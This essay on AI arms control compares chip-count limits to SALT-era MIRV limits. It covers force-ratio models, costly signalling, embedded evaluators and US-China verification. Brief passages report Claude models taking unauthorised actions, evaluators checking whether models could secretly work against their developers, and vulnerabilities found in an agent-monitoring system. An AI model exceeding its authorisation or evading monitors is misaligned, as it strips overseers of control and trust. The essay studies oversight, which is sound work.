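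Both sides were fitting missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon was designed for 10 to 14. In a chapter of Krepon, Wheeler and Mason's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016), Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin calculate that MIRVs added 5,000 American warheads between 1970 and 1978, bringing the total to almost 10,000, without any increase in the planned number of missiles. Some of this growth came before the agreement.

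The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974. By 1978–79, almost 500 of its roughly 1,400 land-based missiles were MIRVed, and these carried more than 3,000 warheads, according to Pavel Podvig's study of Soviet archives, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). American land-based missiles carried about 2,200. The United States still had more strategic warheads overall, but it had lost the advantage on land that had justified the unequal ceilings.

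Negotiators could have limited MIRVs by banning flight tests. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Michael Krepon notes that a US government advisory committee thought such a ban could be monitored without inspectors on the ground. He argues that hard-liners in Washington and Moscow wanted MIRVs and chose not to negotiate a ban. Henry Kissinger, who led the American side, said in 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon doubts that Kissinger was being candid, because everyone involved knew that warhead numbers would rise. A ban on testing AI models would be harder to monitor, since a developer can test a new model inside a data centre without anyone outside noticing.

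Counting warheads would not have settled the matter either, because a stock large enough to threaten cities could be useless against missile silos. In August 1974 Kissinger suggested letting the Soviet Union have more launchers if the United States could have more missiles with MIRVs. According to the OSD Historical Office, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, called MIRVs "a lot of crap" because a warhead that was too small and inaccurate could not destroy a silo. Poseidon warheads could still destroy a city.

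Outsiders also find quality harder to judge than numbers. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Test records that Podvig examined show that the distance was 350 to 400 metres. A warhead's power against a silo varies with the inverse square of this distance, so at the midpoints of the two ranges the Americans overestimated that power by a factor of about 2.25. Podvig calculates that Soviet missiles did not reach the ability to destroy silos that American estimates had credited them with a decade earlier until 1991, and then only barely. Meanwhile, fear of a "window of vulnerability" had helped to justify a large American build-up.

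### Lanchester's square law

How much quality makes up for a shortage of numbers? The British engineer Frederick Lanchester gave a mathematical answer for battles during the First World War. Suppose A fighters face B fighters, and anyone can aim at anyone on the other side. Let a and b be the rates at which one fighter on each side kills opponents. Then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts above zero, side B runs out of fighters first. A side's strength is therefore

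strength = quality × number²

Thayer Watkins of San José State University recounts Lanchester's example of a machine gunner who is 16 times as effective as a rifleman. In this example, 250 machine gunners match 1,000 riflemen, because 16 × 250² equals 1,000². Each gunner faces four riflemen and so survives a quarter as long as a rifleman would, which cuts the sixteenfold advantage to fourfold. With 300 machine gunners, their side would win and have about 166 left. A side outnumbered three to one would need fighters nine times as effective.

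Numbers matter less when fighters cannot concentrate their fire, as in one-to-one duels or when both sides shoot blindly into an area. Strength is then quality times number, and 63 machine gunners would slightly outmatch the 1,000 riflemen. Hiding can help a small force even more. In an ambush version of the equations, ten hidden fighters with a thousandfold advantage in effectiveness defeat 100 exposed ones, with five of the ten surviving.

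The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, compared the square law with historical battle data and found little support for it. The law leaves out retreat, terrain and crowding, so it is better for explaining why concentration might matter than for predicting who will win.

It is also a poor model for most uses of AI. If two countries each use AI to search for software flaws, one country's copies do not destroy the other's, so doubling the copies at best doubles the work done. The linear rule is closer, and a cyberattack resembles an ambush in that the attacker can study a visible network while staying hidden. But both rules assume that even a weak fighter can do some damage, and an AI model may be unable to do a task at all.

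### More copies or a better model

Some work divides easily. A million separate code files can go to a million copies of a model, so a country with twice as many chips will finish in about half the time. Other work is a long chain of steps in which an early mistake ruins everything after it.

Suppose a weaker model makes one fatal mistake in every 100 steps, and a stronger one makes one in every 1,000. The table shows the chance that a single copy of each finishes, and how many copies of the weaker model would together match the chance of one copy of the stronger.

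| Steps in the task | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker copies needed to match one stronger copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 5 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 140 |
| 2,000 | 2 in a billion | 14% | 78 million |

For short tasks, running more copies on more chips can make up for a weaker model. As tasks get longer, the number of copies needed soon becomes impractical, and a model that can't come up with an idea the task requires would fail however many copies ran. The table also overstates the weaker model's chances, because it assumes that copies fail independently and that somebody can recognise the one that succeeded. In practice, copies of the same model often make the same mistakes. Recognising success is easy when a computer can check a mathematical proof, but much harder when the task is to design a vaccine or judge a rival's intentions.

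OpenAI's experience with mathematics may be an example of a minimum ability. Pachocki wrote that the company had tested its models on open problems for more than a year, but groundbreaking results began only after it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. His account does not include how many copies of the older models OpenAI had run on each problem, or for how long, so a much larger effort with those models might have succeeded. But the results are consistent with the table, in which a modest fall in the error rate makes a long task possible.

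Giving an existing model more compute can let it solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves, could solve harder tasks when allowed to use more compute. Evaluators usually limit how much compute an agent may use, and results the institute published in March 2026 suggested that modest limits had understated what models could do in cyberattacks. A country with more chips can therefore get somewhat more capability out of the same model, as well as run more copies of it.

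In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The result depended on both the quality and the quantity of its AI agents. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for a single agent, if one agent could have done all the work in turn. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents also depended on an idea from outside OpenAI.

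Running 10,000 agents may not take many chips. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and each agent writes 50 tokens a second, the agents together need about 10^17 FLOP a second, which 300 H100s can supply at a third of full speed. The true figure may be many times higher, because a frontier model is probably larger and agents also use compute to read. Even 30 times as many chips would fit in a facility slightly too small for inspectors to find reliably. Another country would find it harder to obtain the model than the chips.

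### Equal stocks, unequal power

Suppose a treaty allows two countries a million H100-equivalents each. The unit adjusts for chip speed but not for the models the chips run. If one country has the stronger model in the table and the other has the weaker, the first has about five times as much power on tasks of 100 steps. On tasks of 2,000 steps, the second can hardly compete. Because the advantage depends on the length of the task, negotiators could not restore equality by giving the weaker side a fixed number of extra chips.

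The gap can also open quickly. The United States took about eight years to fit MIRVs to its missiles, and satellites could watch the submarines go in and out of dock. A country that has trained a better model can copy it onto its existing chips in a few days. An inspector's count of those chips would still be accurate, but it would be a much worse measure of what the country can do.

A chip count is still useful. A stock of 1,000 chips cannot defend every hospital and power station at once, however good the model it runs, and an inspector can rule out some threats by showing that a country has too few chips to carry them out. But a large stock does not prove that its owner can do anything in particular.

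### When the models stop improving

A treaty that freezes models as well as chips would preserve the balance between members as long as they all complied, because their models would age equally. But each year, compliant members would become less able to deter a country outside the treaty or a member that secretly continued training. At the older pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a two-year freeze would leave them 28 points behind a rival at the frontier, which is more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

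The members would still have all their chips, and their old models could still do everything they did on the day of the freeze. But those models would be worst at whatever the rival's newer models had just learned to do, and running more copies would not add the missing skills.

SALT I let both sides improve their missiles, so its cap on numbers failed to limit the threat. Forbidding improvements would have kept the cap meaningful, but it would have left the United States and the Soviet Union with ageing forces while China and others built new ones. India's draft nuclear doctrine emphasizes quality by promising a minimum force while refusing limits on research.

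As a compromise, negotiators could let treaty members improve their models only enough to match the best model outside the treaty. They could measure an open-weight model directly, but they would have to guess at the capability of an outsider's secret model. The Soviet missile estimates show how wrong such guesses can be. If members overestimated the outsider's model, the treaty would let them race to match a capability that did not exist.

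### Capacity held in reserve

A force can deter without being in use. India's draft nuclear doctrine requires the country to be able to move very quickly from peacetime arrangements to forces ready for use. If a rival believes that this shift would be quick and that the weapons would survive until it was complete, warheads in storage could deter an attack almost as well as warheads on alert.

For AI, the reserve could be a strong model that a government or company has trained but does not use, along with chips that normally serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's labs and Meta's, together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A treaty that counted only their chips would miss most of the hardware that could run their models in an emergency.

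The reserve still has to clear hurdles like Wohlstetter's. The model's parameters and enough chips must survive an attack, including one on the power supply. Officials need legal authority to take over a company's chips, and staff who know how to use them. The model also becomes easier to steal if it has to run in other companies' data centres. A government that has never rehearsed any of this may be unable to use its reserve, and the reserve cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

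### Whether compute still dominates

People who favour counting chips can reply that an advantage in quantity leads to an advantage in quality, because a country with more chips can run more experiments, train better models and generate better data. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. Qian reports that compute shortages leave researchers in Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder for the laboratories to attract talent from the United States.

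Compute remains important even though pretraining uses a smaller share of it, because companies also use compute to improve their models in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that pretraining's share of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. Over the same period, post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%.

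METR attributes Anthropic's acceleration mostly to AI help with research rather than to extra training compute. This seems to count against the reply, but the models that help also run on chips, and a company with fewer chips could not run as many of them. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. Since August, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development work and taken some part in more than 90% of it.

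It could not have got the same result by running 30,000 copies of a model from 2023, either. The agents are useful because they are good enough to write working code and run experiments. Compute is also only one of the inputs needed to make better models. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress comes from algorithmic progress, which depends on skilled work as well as compute for experiments. Even the rest includes spending on data. More chips therefore make better models likely, but do not guarantee them.

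Turning more compute into a better model also takes time. If a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of about 13 months, as the Institute for Progress estimated, a country that is six months behind would need nearly four times its rival's compute to offset the gap by scale alone. It would then have to obtain the chips, do the experiments and train the model. In a crisis that lasts a few weeks, a government can change only how many copies it runs of the models it already has. Over several years, a larger stock of compute could well decide who has the better model.

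A treaty can deliberately weaken the link between how many chips a side has and how good its models are. If it caps training runs and restricts research, as MIRI proposes, extra chips mostly run more copies of existing models. Chip counts would then be an even worse guide to whose models will be better, and the quality of each side's models when the treaty began would matter more.

If AI takes over research without such restrictions, the link could become much stronger. Pachocki thinks progress in pretraining could jump as progress in mathematics did, perhaps as soon as 2027, because researchers have often missed simple insights for years. The first country whose models reached that point could use all its chips to run capable AI researchers, while a rival with the same number of chips could not. An equal cap on chips would therefore not keep the two countries equal. By the time the rival's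 models reached that point, the leader's might be a generation or more ahead.

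## Assurance: convincing others that a limit is kept

Two countries with the same number of chips can have very different models, so each will want evidence that the other is holding back. This is harder to provide than evidence of a weapon, which a government can give by testing a missile in public to deter an attack. To show that it is keeping a limit, a government has to prove that it has no hidden data centre, for example, and that it won't start building one next month. Even a thousand photographs of empty buildings can't rule out an occupied one somewhere else.

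### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz gave the name "security dilemma" to a common problem between states. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in response, and all end up worse off even if nobody wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A tank can be used for either purpose, so it alarms neighbours more than a coastal fort, which can only defend.

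Like tanks, AI chips can serve attack or defense, since a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. An article in War on the Rocks cites a comparison of missile silos and biotechnology by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos are large and immobile and have one purpose. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a plant full of commercial secrets. A training cluster falls between the two, because outsiders can see the building but not what its chips are doing. A government can therefore be sincere about its restraint and still look dangerous to its rival.

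### Costly signals

Promises do little to convince others that a limit is kept, because a government that plans to cheat will make the same promises as one that doesn't. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a commitment more believable. A leader can sink costs by spending money now that he can't get back, for example to move an army to the border. Or he can tie his hands by doing something that will leave him worse off later if he backs down, such as making a public pledge that voters would punish him for breaking.

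Fearon wrote mainly about threats, and Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A reassuring signal has to be one that a trustworthy government is willing to send and an aggressive one is not. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 soldiers and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A leader planning to invade western Europe would have needed those tanks, so the cut would have been a much greater sacrifice for him than for a leader who wanted peace.

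Probability theory shows how much a signal should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer thinks there is a chance p that the other party is trustworthy, and a trustworthy party would always send the signal. If q is the chance that an untrustworthy party would send it too, then

belief after the signal = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

| Chance that an untrustworthy party would do the same (q) | Belief that the party is trustworthy, starting from 50% |
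|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 17% | 86% |
| 10% | 91% |

A signal that untrustworthy parties are as likely to send as trustworthy ones should not change an observer's trust. Kydd also asked how much trust a government needs before it will cooperate. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other side holds back at 3, an open race at 2, and holding back while the other side races at 0. It should cooperate only if it is at least 67% sure that the other side can be trusted to hold back. If holding back while the other side races is worth −4 instead, it needs to be 86% sure. An observer who starts at 50% therefore needs a signal that trustworthy parties would always send, but that no more than half of untrustworthy parties would send in the first case and no more than one in six in the second.

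A few hidden chips tend to give a cheater a larger advantage under a tight limit, because everyone else has less compute. A government that accepts a very low cap therefore needs better evidence that its rival is complying than one that accepts a generous cap.

### What outsiders can know about Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using new models in capabilities research. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

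The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the dates. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the newsletter says nobody outside will see the day the run begins. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety, security and alignment work (making models behave as intended) and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of the jobs that used the new model.

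One piece of evidence predates the announcement. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month. A company that makes false statements in a prospectus risks lawsuits and penalties, so Anthropic had tied its hands in Fearon's sense. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that the company probably did delay something. But outsiders still can't tell whether the run would otherwise have started on time, since a company waiting for late chips or unfinished data could describe the wait as caution.

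It is also unclear how much Anthropic lost by the delay. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds were also due to buy them that day. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is right, a company with no intention of slowing down could make the same announcement and lose little, so q would be near the top of the table.

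Anthropic made a greater sacrifice to signal restraint earlier in the year, when it held back the Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. Outsiders can also check a delayed release more easily than a delayed training run, because customers notice when a product is missing. OpenAI's decision on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra was visible in this way; KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists it among the year's incidents. But a company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research, so a delayed release is poor evidence that its progress has slowed.

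Well before November, observers doubted Anthropic's motives in calling for a slowdown. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for its listing days before urging laboratories to slow or pause. Gizmodo later argued that such calls let companies look like champions of safety without doing much. The suspicion may be unfair, but a company can't remove it with more statements.

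Anthropic had also paused some training at the end of August, after Claude models took unauthorised actions, and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such criteria would reassure outsiders more than a fixed date if outsiders could see what they required and whether a team had met them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of companies' ad hoc decisions to slow down.

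### Evaluators inside the companies

The proposed remedy is to give outsiders direct access. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which he called the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. He cited the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside large banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. METR began work inside Anthropic in October. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of AI models.

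| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must be told before serious talks with staff it has not approved |
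| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators. Only evaluators at the lowest level, who do narrow investigations, need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, starts at that level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

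OpenAI's terms are stricter. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), noting that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

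These assignments were also designed mainly to find out whether models are safe. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will do at OpenAI:

- Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
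- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI is keeping to a slower pace. METR may be better placed to check this at Anthropic. Its staff could confirm the date pretraining starts and check internal job records against the 14-day rule. Publishing that date and a list of violations would reveal almost nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, so this would be one of the easiest ways for the company to answer its critics.

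Access helps evaluators find problems. METR reported in October that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But six people can read only a small part of what a frontier laboratory produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, warns of "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He thinks the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure.

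Bank examiners also have legal powers, and the bank doesn't choose them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A company could still end that access. Amodei's November essay proposes a law requiring embedded evaluators at all frontier companies, which would help with this if companies could no longer dismiss evaluators they disliked.

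Companies also have reason to be cautious about adding evaluators, since each one gives spies another person to target, even though it makes the company's claims more believable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. The METR staff inside Anthropic cannot share what they learn even with colleagues who work with the company on other projects.

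### Assurance between governments

A report on Anthropic by American researchers the company chose, with passages the company removed, may reassure some Americans. Officials in Beijing have much less reason to believe it, and it would not cover a secret government project. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical verification could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

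Twelve Chinese, American and other researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published on 24 November. They start from lessons of past cooperation and ask how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, someone could check the claim that "no training run at this site used more than 10^24 FLOP", but "AI must stay under human control", which Xi and Trump have both endorsed in some form, is too broad to check.

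Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches that they regard as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Embedded evaluators are a clear example of oversight, cryptographic statements about what a chip has computed are a form of proof, and power meters or network taps probably count as infrastructure. Using several approaches would protect against the failure of one, as in Baker and Kulp's six-layer scheme. Shih and colleagues want the two countries to develop verification tools in a way that both trust, and to test them with government authorities and industry. They don't present any of the mechanisms as ready for a treaty, and they wrote the paper to prepare for AI systems that may need stronger measures.

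Past cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear security gives reasons for both hope and caution. From the mid-1990s their nuclear laboratories exchanged methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated the equipment together in Beijing. The programme collapsed soon afterwards, when a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. The two countries later cooperated on the narrower task of replacing the weapons-grade uranium in Chinese-built research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria with safer fuel.

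The most useful precedent for AI companies may come from accounting. For years Beijing refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies that sold shares in New York. A 2020 US law put those companies at risk of removal from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let inspectors examine audit records in Hong Kong. Chinese companies stood to lose a lot of money, and the inspectors wanted business records rather than military secrets. Training logs are business records too, but a frontier AI company's logs could also help a rival government's engineers, so Beijing and Washington would both be more reluctant to open them.

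Governments could start with less. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the United States and China share information about emerging threats and compare ways of testing for dangerous capabilities. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a permanent forum on AI incidents, modelled on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. China cancelled a round of those talks in August 2022, when the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A channel that either side can suspend during a dispute gives little assurance in a crisis, when governments would most need it.

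### Warning or a cap

An agreement could require each side to announce large training runs without forbidding any, which would go further than a hotline but not as far as a cap. In a version described in War on the Rocks, national laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A secretariat run by both countries would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The countries would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences.

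The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain about missiles in 1988. Each agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that the other would not mistake a test for an attack. The agreement did not limit how many missiles either side could build or launch.

| | Warning agreement | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Large runs that nobody declared | All runs above the limit |
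| What a cheater gains | Surprise | A model that nobody else may build |
| Cost of setting the number too low | More declarations | Loss of useful models |
| Protection against a dangerous model | Little, if its developer declares it | Substantial, if the number is right |

Warning requires less trust, because a government that discovers a rival's undeclared run is free to start its own immediately. In the earlier example, the government loses less if it is deceived, so it can sign when it is less sure of its rival. Negotiators can also set a low threshold without burdening developers much, since a developer who crosses it only has to file a declaration.

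In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues want to halt the growth of dangerous capabilities. A warning agreement can't do that, because it allows both countries to keep racing in full view of each other. Each declaration might even prompt the other side to begin a larger run. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also have missed most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, so the notices might not cover the runs that matter.

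The value of the notice depends on what the other side can do with it. Suppose a developer must declare a run 60 days ahead, and the run takes about five weeks on 100,000 H100s. A rival then has about 95 days before the model exists. A government with spare chips could use that time to prepare its own run, but it could not build a frontier data centre, since even the fastest completed expansion of such a site took about four months. Warning is therefore more useful to countries that keep large stocks of chips. Under a very low cap, a country that was warned would have little to respond with.

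### Stocks that reassure and stocks that deter

The features that make a stock of chips reassuring tend to make it a poor deterrent. Chips reassure a rival most when they are few, easy to see and slow to replace. A government that fears cheating or attack wants plenty of good chips and models, ready to use at short notice and kept in protected places that its enemy doesn't fully know. Negotiators can choose the size, visibility and reversibility of a limit separately.

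| Choice | What reassures a rival | What deters it | A compromise | What the compromise gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A small stock | A large stock | Many chips, with a cap on each training run | Time to react if a party leaves openly |
| Visibility | Every site declared | Some sites secret | A sealed list that inspectors open site by site | Quick proof that the list is complete |
| Reversibility | Chips destroyed | Chips ready to restart | Chips in storage, with a known restart time | Some speed and some reassurance |

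Allowing many chips but only small training runs would let each country run plenty of copies of its existing models for defence and its economy. It would also preserve the threat to resume the race, but it would make an open breakout faster. A small stock of chips slows an open breakout but reassures only a government that is already confident about what its rival might have hidden.

Submarines gave nuclear powers a partial way to verify limits without exposing their weapons. Under New START, American inspectors could examine a Russian submarine's missiles in port before it returned to sea, so each side knew the number of missiles without knowing their location. Large data centres can't hide in this way, but sealed devices like the flexHEG might eventually let a chip report that it exists and what work it is doing without revealing where it is.

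A government could also use cryptography to reveal its sites in stages. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten described a method for nuclear weapons in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). At signing, a state hands over a complete declaration in a coded form that others can't read and the state can't later change. It then discloses one entry at a time, as inspections proceed and trust grows, so an attacker would not get a full list of targets on the first day. If intelligence agencies find a suspicious data centre, the state has to show that the site was on the original list. The drawback is that a rival would need years of inspections before it could be confident that the declaration was complete.

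**Reversibility.** Reassurance and deterrence make opposite demands on the time it takes to put stored chips back to work. Other governments want the restart to be slow, so that they can react if the owner abandons the agreement. The owner wants it to be quick enough to catch up with a cheater. In symbols, the restart time has to satisfy

time others need to react < restart time < time left before a hidden cheater succeeds

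Suppose governments need three months to react to an open restart, and a hidden project needs 12 months but inspectors find it after five. That leaves seven months, so a restart time between three and seven months gives governments time to react to an open restart and also lets them restart before the hidden project finishes. If the hidden project needs only six months, one month is left and no restart time meets both requirements. Better training methods shorten the hidden project every year, so an agreement that meets both requirements at first can stop meeting them even if nobody breaks a rule. Inspectors could partly offset this by finding hidden projects sooner.

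One side also has to cut first. If the United States moved a large share of its chips into monitored storage abroad, it would send China a signal that a government intent on racing would be very unlikely to send, but it would be at a serious disadvantage if China did not follow. Moving 1% would be safe but would persuade almost nobody. A government could ease this choice by moving a large share in instalments and publishing in advance what its rival must do before each one. Each side would then risk only one instalment at a time, though officials who fear losing the lead in AI might find even the first too large.
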